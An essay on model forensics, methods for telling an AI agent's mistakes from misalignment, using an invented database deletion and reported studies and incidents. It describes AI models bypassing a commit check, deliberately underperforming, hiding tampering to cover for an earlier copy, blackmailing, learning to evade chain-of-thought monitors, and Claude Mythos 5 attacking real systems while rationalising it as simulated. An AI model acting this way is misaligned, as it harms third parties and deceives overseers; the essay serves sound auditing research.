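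If the agent takes the action in none of 100 reruns, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of reruns. If the agent takes the action in 11 of 200 reruns, the best estimate is 5.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%. These calculations assume that each rerun uses fresh random numbers, since twenty reruns with the same seed may amount to only one.

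Before starting, the investigator should decide how many reruns to do and what counts as the action. Someone who stops at the first deletion will tend to overestimate the rate. The definition matters because in a rerun the agent may delete a different volume, or ask for permission and then delete "cust-old" without waiting for an answer.

Failing to reproduce the deletion doesn't clear the agent. The database is gone, and the storage provider's log shows which command deleted it. If the reruns never produce that command, the company may have run too few of them, or used a newer model or a different environment. Someone may also have altered the record, which is a reason to check it again. The company should report how many reruns it tried and what deletion rate they can rule out.

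A low rate doesn't prove that the deletion was an accident either. An employee who steals once a year still steals deliberately, and an agent that knows an action is unwanted may take it in only one run out of a hundred. Conversely, an agent that misreads the volume's name in every run will delete it by mistake every time. Investigators need other evidence to establish whether the agent knew the deletion was unwanted.

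Large deployments also make rare behaviour likely to cause incidents. If the ticket company's agents carry out 5,000 similar clean-up jobs, an action that occurs in one in 5,000 jobs on average has a 63% chance of happening at least once. Investigators who start from one bad run should therefore expect to find a low rate fairly often, whatever the cause. The company should multiply that rate by the number of future jobs before deciding whether it is acceptable.

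### Rebuilding the environment

An investigator can answer some questions without the environment. To find out how often the agent's next step is to delete the volume, the investigator can stop each rerun at the first tool call. But in the example, the agent lists the volume's contents in 60% of runs. Whether it would then have deleted the volume depends on what the listing contained, so the investigator has to supply a listing to continue those runs.

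Replaying an agent's decision is harder than rerunning a calculation. Gruber and Hilgert note that the model, the environment and the evolving context jointly determine what an agent does, so the same instructions may not leave the same traces. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the ability to replicate an incident "far from given" and sets a saved transcript and file system snapshots as the minimum. There are three main ways to supply the rest of what a replay needs.

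**Restoring a snapshot** gives the agent real files and working tools, but whatever the snapshot lacks or changes biases the replay. A snapshot taken the morning after the deletion won't contain "cust-old", so the company would have to restore the volume from a backup that may be months old. The restored copy might have a newer creation date, or lack the recent files that showed the volume was in use. The agent's credential may no longer work, and its clock will show a different day unless someone resets it. Outside services that the agent used will have changed too.

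**Serving recorded tool results** avoids some of these problems. In its mocked replay mode, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, NovaFabric, returns the saved result when the agent repeats a recorded call, and stops the replay if anything diverges. Stopping is safer than returning the nearest saved result, which might belong to a different call. But it means that runs resembling the original are more likely to finish. Suppose that 60 of 100 reruns diverge and stop, and that the agent deletes the volume in 36 of the other 40. The deletion rate is 90% among completed runs, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, depending on what would have happened in the 60 that stopped. The investigator should report all 100 runs, including those that stopped.

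**Simulating tool results with another model**, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests for live services, lets every rerun continue. The simulator has to invent whatever the record doesn't contain, and these inventions can influence the decision under investigation. It might describe "cust-old" as a backup because of its name, which would encourage the deletion, or add a warning that the real service never gave. The agent might also notice that the results look artificial and behave as it would in a test. The investigator can measure some of this bias by simulating results that the company did record and comparing them with the real ones.

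The ticket company could combine these methods by using recorded results for as long as the agent repeats its original calls, then switching to a restored copy of the servers and simulating only the services it can't restore. It should track which source supplied each result. If deletions are common in runs with simulated results and rare in runs on the restored servers, the simulator may be causing them.

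## Working out why the agent acted

Suppose the ticket company reruns its agent from just before 02:13, and the agent deletes "cust-old" in 10% of the runs. The company then knows how often to expect the deletion, but not whether the agent misread the volume's name or recognised the live database and deleted it anyway.

Researchers call this kind of inquiry model forensics. They used to call it model incrimination, although an investigation may also clear the model. The main aim is to tell a mistake from misalignment, which depends on whether the model knew that the user wouldn't want the action. Some cases fall in between. For example, the agent may have known that the volume held live data but not that anyone would object to destroying it, because it thought the engineer's request covered it.

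In *Model Incrimination*, researchers read the chain of thought to find possible explanations for a model's behavior, then test them by changing the model's prompt or surroundings. Nobody can look up a model's true motive, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

### Testing explanations of the deletion

At the ticket company, the work would go roughly like this:

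1. Read the reasoning from many reruns as well as from the original run, and list every explanation it suggests.
2. Work out where those explanations predict different behaviour.
3. Make a counterfactual edit, which changes one part of the transcript that matters under some explanations and not under others.
4. Resample the agent many times from both the original and the edited transcript.
5. Compare how often it deletes the volume.

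Three explanations would be worth testing at the start:

| Explanation | Rename the volume "cust-live" | Add "don't delete anything customers use" | Ask for a report at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent took the volume for a leftover copy | Deletions nearly stop | Deletions continue | It reports deleting an old copy |
| The agent knew the data was live but thought it had permission | Deletions continue | Deletions nearly stop | It reports deleting live data |
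| The agent knew the engineer would object | Deletions continue | Deletions continue | It may leave the deletion out or disguise it |

Such edits are easy to get wrong. Renaming the volume "cust-live" removes a hint that the data is old, but it also adds a hint that somebody is using it. More reruns with a neutral name, such as "cust-7", would separate the two effects. The reruns also have to start from a point before the agent drew conclusions from the name. If investigators change the name but keep the agent's later remark that the volume looks like a leftover copy, the agent continues from reasoning about a name that is no longer there.

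One cause can also hide the effect of another. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked the open model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. A file revealed that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and Kimi raised the problem in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden lowered this to 59%, a difference small enough to be chance. But after the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tested each factor separately would have missed the country's effect.

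### A model that avoided work

In the most instructive case in *Model Incrimination*, Kimi K2 Thinking bypasses an error check that blocks its work in 13% of runs. Before every commit (a saved change to the code), a type checker looks for a common kind of coding error. Kimi has to commit one small file, but to do so honestly it must fix all the errors already in the code. Its reasoning often includes the remark that fixing them would be a lot of work.

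Kimi might have been avoiding effort, or it might have thought it wasn't supposed to touch the errors. If it was avoiding effort, workarounds should become rarer as the number of errors falls, and they did so smoothly. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes advise leaving the errors alone when someone describes the situation to it in the third person, but it never did. The paper concludes that Kimi has a real disposition to choose actions that take less effort.

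It is still unclear whether Kimi knew the user would object. To test this, the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. Only a broad review would reveal the workaround, so if Kimi wanted to hide it, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround than after an honest fix, but it did not.

How far this clears Kimi depends on how likely a model would be to cover up if it knew. Suppose an investigator initially puts the probability that Kimi knew at 50%, and assumes that a model would never show the pattern if it didn't know. If a model that knew would show the pattern 90% of the time, its absence lowers the probability to about 9%. If a model that knew would show it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%.

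The true figure could be low for several reasons. Kimi may have suspected a test, it may not have understood what the review options meant, or it may be willing to cut corners but not to hide having done so. Researchers could check whether Kimi understood the options by telling it to conceal a workaround and seeing whether it then picks the narrow review. If it doesn't, the test can't detect concealment, and the original result means very little. *Model Incrimination* treats the result as an absence of evidence with known confounds, which seems right.

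### Alarming behaviour with ordinary causes

The blocked commit is one of the paper's six environments. The other four rows come from Singh and colleagues, though the paper also examines a close variant of their maths test. In each case, one change to the environment made a large difference.

| Environment | Behaviour before the change | Change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked commit | Kimi K2 Thinking got round the check in 13% of runs | Fewer errors to fix | Steadily rarer |
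| Funding email | Kimi K2.5 told investors about the surveillance in 65% | Remove the ethical problem | 35% |
| Tampered test | DeepSeek R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% | A human whistleblower did the tampering, instead of an earlier copy of R1 | 7.4% |
| Secret number | Kimi K2 Thinking read the answer from a file in 76.8% | Make the honest method reliable | 8.1% |
| Maths test | OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed in 31.6% | Clarify what the user wants | 0% |

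In the tampered test, R1 finds a note from an earlier copy of itself, which made a test too easy so that nobody could use the results to develop autonomous weapons. R1 then had to report anything suspicious on a form, and it often said there was nothing. It seems to have been motivated more by consistency with its earlier copy than by opposition to the military. Its reasoning kept returning to the idea that it was the same model and ought to be consistent, and it denied seeing anything suspicious far less often when the tamperer was a person with the same aim. Greater trust in its own note probably doesn't explain the difference, since R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in the two versions (12.2% and 16.6%). This motive could still be harmful, because a model that covers for its earlier copies could do so in worse circumstances, but it needs a different remedy from opposition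 to weapons.

Overeagerness is a more common explanation. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter on recent research, describes Gram, an automated Google DeepMind audit in which Gemini models sabotaged something in 2–3% of simulated runs. In most of these cases, the models treated the scenario as fiction or improved a number the user had asked about while ignoring limits the user had only implied. Removing explicit threats or spelling out the limits brought sabotage close to zero.

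Hopman and colleagues' blackmail result is less reassuring. Removing one line of the prompt prevented most of the blackmail, and Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate. Self-preservation, the obvious motive, may therefore be the wrong one. But Claude Opus 4.1 still blackmailed in 18% of runs without that line, which needs explaining, and a prompt that sets off blackmail is dangerous whatever the motive. The result describes an older model, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

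The correct explanation may also be one that nobody would think of in advance. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results after researchers planted defamatory content about the company in the real results. Anthropic found that the model had taken the planted text for a prompt injection, an attempt to smuggle in instructions, which it had been trained to ignore. If investigators had considered only random error and loyalty to Anthropic, which is what the behavior looked like, they could have tested both carefully and still missed the cause.

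An agent's behaviour alone doesn't establish its motive, because the same action can fit many explanations. Each experiment rules out only the explanations that predicted a different result. Artificial tests make motives even harder to identify, and *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* warns that an environment can be contrived in many ways. For example, in the game studied in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking*, a model can win only by hacking. If it hacks, it may be cheating, or it may have concluded that hacking was the puzzle's intended solution.

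### The dispute over o3

In the maths test, the model reads documentation stating that if it scores above 50%, the developers will retrain it to remove its maths ability instead of deploying it. Some models then get questions wrong on purpose. They may be trying to secure their own deployment, or they may take the documentation as a hint that the user wants a low score. Inability doesn't explain the wrong answers, because when Singh and colleagues reversed the rule and penalised low scores, only about 1% of R1's runs fell below the threshold.

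R1's reasoning was full of confusion about what the user wanted, so Singh and colleagues tried two ways of making the user's wishes clearer without telling the model to do its best. In one, they deleted the statement that the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and marked the section on consequences as a note for developers. In the other, they moved that section into a list of deleted text. The consequences still applied, but the model could tell that the user hadn't meant it to see them. Deliberate underperformance fell from 60.5% to 4.2% in R1 and from 31.6% to zero in o3. Singh and colleagues concluded that confusion explains nearly all of the underperformance, though they were less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

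In the discussion under *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a commenter whose team had studied o3 in a similar environment objected that concluding a model is merely confused requires as much caution as concluding it is misaligned. The commenter added that their team had never claimed the motive was self-preservation. Singh and colleagues agreed on the need for caution. They said that they hadn't attempted a direct replication, that their claims covered only their own environment, and that by self-preservation they meant underperforming to avoid the consequences for the model's own sake. They still considered the two edits significant evidence.

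The edits show that o3 stops underperforming once the user's wishes are clear, but they are weaker evidence of why it underperformed when those wishes were unclear. A model that preferred to be deployed might exploit an ambiguous instruction and obey a clear one. The first edit also removed a sentence about deployment, which could have weakened that preference as well as the confusion. The second edit is better evidence because it left the consequences in place. A further experiment could keep the confusing documentation but apply the consequences to an unrelated model. If o3 was confused, it should still underperform, whereas if it preferred to be deployed, it would have no reason to.

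Researchers can also remove ambiguity about what the user wants. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes minimal tests in which researchers can tell a model that it is being tested for reward hacking, that hacking would be misaligned, and that they don't want it. They built these tests after seeing a model correctly identify alignment tests and still choose the misaligned action. If the model still misbehaves after being told all three things, confusion about the user's wishes is no longer a good explanation, though the model may still doubt that the statements are sincere.

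### Where the reasoning text misleads

A chain of thought can suggest the right hypothesis, as R1's remarks about consistency did, and still misstate how much each reason mattered. When Singh and colleagues made Kimi K2.5 justify its changes to the funding email, it cited protecting investors in every run where it raised the problem, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. But removing the ethical problem had about three times the effect of any other single edit. Kimi's account was more accurate when it had to rank its reasons, and it put human rights first.

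In the secret number test, Kimi K2 Thinking has to find a number using guesses and unreliable hints, but it can also find the file that holds the answer. When the researchers asked it after a run in which it had cheated, it called reading the file legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did when they described the same conduct in the third person. So the model can recognise that this is cheating, but that doesn't prove the recognition influenced it while it was cheating. The same doubt applies to the blocked commit. Kimi's third-person advice there shows what it can work out when asked, which may not be what it had worked out at the time.

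Often the text doesn't show whether the model knew it was misbehaving. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful behaviour by agents, grades how fully an agent reasons about what it is doing. In one example, an email told staff to use a new system's web interface, but the agent assigned work in bulk through a programming interface that was still running. It explained that this was efficient but never acknowledged that it might be unapproved. The grader marked the reasoning as partial. For five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, misaligned actions came with partial reasoning more often than with full reasoning. *AM-Bench* takes this as support for the view that agents can misbehave without being fully aware of their situation. That is plausible, but an agent may also register something without writing it down.

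Training can also make a model's chain of thought less informative. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports an experiment in which researchers trained open models on documents describing a monitor that reads the chain of thought. On one task, gpt-oss-120b's undetected deception rose from 1.7% to 25.7% as the model replaced explicit mentions of a defect with vague deliberation. The documents explained how to avoid the monitor, and the effect shrank sharply when they made up only a tenth of the training text, so ordinary training would probably do much less. Investigators should still expect some models to leave out the explicit statements that would reveal deception.

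### Whether a model has motives

All of this assumes that a model has something like a motive. Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has objected that it may not. A network could represent a belief at one token and not at the next, or one part of it could drive an action while another part represents that action as wrong. In that case, the question "did it know?" has no single answer. Kimi's two verdicts on the secret number are roughly what an outside observer would expect to see if a model worked this way.

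The forensics researchers reply that a motive, for their purposes, need only be a simple factor that helps explain behaviour in many contexts. On this view, saying that Kimi avoids effort means predicting that it will take more shortcuts when the honest route is longer, in coding tasks and elsewhere. If those predictions are wrong, so is the claim, whatever is happening inside the network.

This seems to me a workable answer for some behaviours, and it also shows where the method runs out.

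DeepSeek V3.2, another model in the tampered test, hid the tampering more or less often depending on the combination of who had done it and why. Singh and colleagues write that they would have little confidence in predicting its behaviour for a new combination. They also have no principled measure of how well they understand a behaviour, and suggest using predictions about untested conditions to measure their understanding. Similarly, if the ticket company's investigators think the agent deletes anything whose name suggests age, they should predict the deletion rates for "backup-2019" and "legacy-orders" before running the tests.

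### What internal tools add

Singh and colleagues used only methods that work from outside the model. It is hard to judge from real incidents whether access to activations would have helped, because nobody knows the true explanation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours they had chosen, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All then had milder or stricter training to stop them confessing.

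An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
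| Prefilling: the investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering: adding a direction for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

In the three successful cases, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

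Five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training. On models with the stricter training, they lowered success by between three and four percentage points. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

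Some gains were much larger than the averages suggest. With chat alone, the investigator found one hidden behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it succeeded in 15 by prefilling with the helper, which needs no access to activations, so the ticket company could try this on a rented model if the provider allows prefilling.

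These results may not carry over to an incident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that arises naturally, which would make their models too easy to investigate. The investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. It also had to find a tendency with no incident to start from, whereas the ticket company can start from a particular command at a particular time.

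Newer tools have produced better results in a few cases. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one model to describe an activation in sentences and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair for a close match. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that an investigator with an NLA found the root cause of a planted behaviour, while investigators with sparse autoencoders or no access to the model's internals failed. Anthropic also used NLAs on a real problem, tracing Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian to malformed training data. But NLAs make up specific details, so a theme that recurs across many tokens is more trustworthy than a name or number that appears once. Both need confirmation by another method.

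Internal tools may be most useful for checking whether a clean test result is genuine. Anthropic's Jacobian lens finds directions in the activations that correspond to words the model is disposed to say. In a blackmail test, the lens found "fake" among these words before a Claude model wrote anything, and the model blackmailed nobody in 180 runs. When researchers removed 28 directions related to recognising tests, it blackmailed someone in 13 of 180 runs. Removing directions can also disturb other processing, so the 13 cases don't prove that the model would blackmail anyone outside a test. But they show why Kimi's failure to cover up needs this kind of check, which is possible because Kimi's weights are public.

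Another approach is to train a copy that conceals less than the original. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained fresh copies of Llama to imitate some of the AuditBench models' answers to ordinary questions. The copies learned the hidden behaviour more readily than the concealment. When pressed directly, the originals confessed in 22% of answers and the copies, at their peak, in 65%. Given three random answers, an auditor who didn't know the behaviour identified at least its topic in 78% of attempts with the copies and 38% with the originals.

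As a control, Prasanna and colleagues trained a copy on a model with nothing to hide. Under the same questioning, its false confession rate was at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 behaviours but reached 16.5% for the other two, so investigators need to compare a confession with such a baseline. The method worked much less well when the copy started from a different base model, or when the original had the stricter training against confession. It therefore suits a developer, who has the suspect model's earlier versions. A developer who suspects a recent update could also directly compare the versions before and after it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes one method that compares their weights and another that compares their outputs.

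If a copy confessed, the ticket company would learn about a general tendency, such as deleting whatever looks old. To connect that tendency with the deletion at 02:14, investigators would still have to edit the transcript and rerun the agent.

### Finding the right question

At 02:13, the live monitor had only to decide whether to let the command run. Its developers had chosen that question months earlier and could measure how often the monitor answered it correctly. Investigators start without a predefined question, and a tool that answers fixed questions well may not help them work out what to ask.

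In one example from AuditBench, a model hid a habit of writing code that simply returned the answers a test expected. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which pointed almost directly at the habit, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. Checking code for hard-coded answers would have been far easier than thinking to look for them.

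Rohin Shah, whose work supplied the distinction between mistakes and misalignment, makes a similar argument about the chain of thought. Even if a monitor could use the text to answer any yes-or-no question about the agent correctly, investigators could still be stuck, because they read the text partly to learn which questions to ask. If future models reason in a form that people can't read, investigators will need another source of hypotheses, and descriptions from tools such as NLAs are one candidate.

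Once investigators have found a cause, a monitor can often use it. If the ticket company's agent turns out to judge volumes by their names, the monitor can check from the tool calls alone whether the agent listed a volume's contents before trying to delete it.

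## One incident examined both ways: Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package

The ticket company's incident is invented, so nobody can run these methods on it and see whether they agree. In 2026 Anthropic applied most of them to a real run in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on the open internet, then ran its monitors over the same transcript. Anthropic was investigating its own model, and other AI models graded most of the results, but the case still allows an unusually direct comparison of investigation and monitoring.

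### The run

Mythos 5 was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told it in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but did not specify which systems were in scope. The internet connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercise.

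The model reached the real internet at its 30th action. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, hoping the fictional target company would install it. Opening a PyPI account took more than a thousand further actions. The model tried many email providers and looked for a phone number. When it found that a number would cost money, it looked for funds.

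The model published the package at around action 1,400, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package within an hour, and the removal did not depend on what the model believed about its surroundings.

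### Finding the incident and misreading it

Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents within a day. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. By then it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

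Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident because the AI agent it had used to save time overlooked a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while assembling files for METR's outside review, which had not yet begun. In the missed run, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it then broke into a third party's system.

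The wider scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Finding four known cases is a small test of the scan. A scan that caught only 70% of such incidents would still have a 24% chance of finding all four, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like.

Most of the facts in the July report have held up, but its explanation has not. Anthropic wrote that the models had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

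The chain of thought Anthropic had relied on also contained a warning. Early in the run, before publishing anything, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the attack would not be real, because it didn't recognise the genuine certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) and mistook the system clock's correct year, 2026, for a fake date.

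By the end of August, Anthropic had written that the models may have interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing what the prompt had told them. On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July explanation and diagnosed biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means reading evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness means continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

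### What the model wrote and what it could recognise

To look for bias in the reasoning text, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described only three results, or about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

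The comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question that nobody asked the original model during the run. The original model's prompt also gave it a legitimate reason to distrust appearances, and the copies hadn't seen that prompt.

That reason should have weakened as the evidence accumulated. Suppose Mythos 5 had initially thought a simulation was a thousand times more likely than the real internet, and that each result was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent results would have brought the odds to about even, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The actual results weren't independent, because one very elaborate simulation would explain them all. But Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

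### Questioning the model partway through

Anthropic also cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. The model was therefore most likely to acknowledge the risk around the time it chose the plan, when it had the least information about its surroundings.

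The acknowledgements dropped to almost nothing after the software replaced the older context with a summary, then jumped to about 40% after a later summary. Neither a sincere belief in the simulation nor a well-hidden belief that the internet was real should have depended so much on a summary. The model may have had no stable belief about this, which was Lindsey's objection to asking what a model "knew".

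Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27%, still a minority, when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model plays down its concerns when it communicates with people. The wording may account for some of the difference, since other changes in phrasing also altered its answers.

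The model's most damaging answers came when it conceded some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less, although it had received no new evidence.

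### Changing the evidence

Answers like these don't show what caused the actions, so Anthropic edited the transcript and resampled at action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. The edits added details to the preceding tool results, such as certificate information, that pointed towards either the real internet or a simulation.

At action 67, signs of a real internet made the model more likely to write that its target might be real. It did so in about 88% of reruns with those signs and about 11% without them. The signs did not significantly change what it did, and it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without them. In one rerun it wrote that the registry looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

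This is the best evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 attacked because it was confident of being in a simulation, making it less confident should have made the attack rarer. The model did stop uploading the package by its original route when Anthropic added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. So Mythos 5 took some account of whether its target was real, but it needed near-certainty that the target was real before it would stop, whereas a careful person would have stopped unless nearly certain that it was simulated.

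A different edit tested how long an instruction lasts. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then counted how often the model stopped:

| Model's own turns since the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already been following it. If so, a rule that a monitor states when it blocks an action may have much more effect than the same rule in a system prompt from a thousand actions earlier.

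One weakness of these reruns is that they include everything the model did before the edit, so some of the misbehaviour may be the model continuing a pattern already in its context. The longer reruns also relied on another Claude model to simulate the tool results.

The same kind of edit led to different explanations for the other two incidents. Opus 4.7 acted against a real company's website in about 69% of unedited reruns. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%), since the model already took the company to be real. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and almost all of those reruns involved only reading pages or data. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero, so the deciding factor was permission.

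The third incident involved an internal research model that attacked a company, recognised it as real and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign because the newest of the three models had behaved best. But when Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognised the company as real, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. If every ten turns brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 turns, but if its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

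That model's reruns also suggest a simple remedy, which is to let the model abandon a broken task without penalty. Its target had shut down partway through the exercise, which made its task impossible. When Anthropic changed the instructions to allow quitting, the model quit in every rerun, within four turns of finding the target gone.

### Reading the activations

The evidence so far comes from what the model wrote or did. Anthropic also examined the model's activations, using natural language autoencoders and a simpler tool called the template lens.

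Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build both halves of an NLA from copies of the model under study: a verbaliser, which describes the activations h, and a reconstructor, which estimates them from the description as ĥ. The verbaliser earns more reward the smaller the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², and the reconstructor learns to reduce the same distance. The overall quality score is

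share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. They stay readable largely because both copies are first trained on summaries that another Claude model wrote, but they still contain much invented detail. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The advice to trust recurring themes over single details comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who checked descriptions against the input text. They could not check claims about what a model believed this way.

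The template lens, or T-lens, builds a template for each word by averaging the activations that occur just before that word in a large body of text. It then measures how strongly a new activation resembles each template. If the activation resembles the template for "perhaps", the network was in a state that often comes before "perhaps", even if the model then wrote something more confident.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation. For example, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA's description referred to a real one. The T-lens showed activations resembling hedging words, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions in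 sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched control sentences.

Both results would make sense if Mythos 5 had doubts that it didn't write down. But Anthropic calls the results weak and inconclusive, because NLAs can make things up and a score for a single word is hard to interpret. The 19% is also not a level of belief. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to detect whether a model suspected a test, the measurements rose and fell as they should, but a reading of 20% didn't mean that the model was 20% sure. Some of the 44 cases may not reflect doubt at all, since a description of a "real" checkout page might mean only that the page had loaded and worked.

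Anthropic also ran the NLA on 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA's descriptions consistently suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic counted an answer only if at least ten tokens had such descriptions in at least three of five attempts, which guards against descriptions the NLA made up in a single attempt.

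Anthropic offers the benign reading. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task afterwards. The NLA may have described the text without detecting any motive behind it. Repetition in the NLA's output doesn't help distinguish these readings, because an accurate description of the text would recur too.

A causal test could show whether the unspoken doubt affected Mythos 5's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit an NLA's description, reconstruct activations from both the old and new versions, and steer the model along the difference. In one experiment they replaced references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, and in about half of the attempts this changed the rhyme that the model had planned. Investigators could similarly change "real" to "simulated" in the descriptions of Mythos 5's activations. If the model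 then attacked more often, that would mean the doubt had been affecting its behaviour.

### A choice made in training

None of this explains why Mythos 5 reasoned this way more readily than other models. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it identified one decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained with early exercises meant to teach a model to respect boundaries, for instance by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting failure. The other was trained without these exercises and penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

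After the incidents, Anthropic took a copy of the model saved partway through training and continued training it with a broader set of these exercises. Anthropic scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the retrained version about 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. The experiment is a counterfactual edit to training instead of to a transcript, and is stronger evidence than a search of the training data. But it shows what reduces the habit, which may differ from what created it.

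Training may also have encouraged the specific excuse. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified something reckless or dishonest on the grounds that a website was fake. It once paid with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was right about the sandbox in training, and a model trained mostly in simulations may assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure.

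### The monitors on the same transcripts

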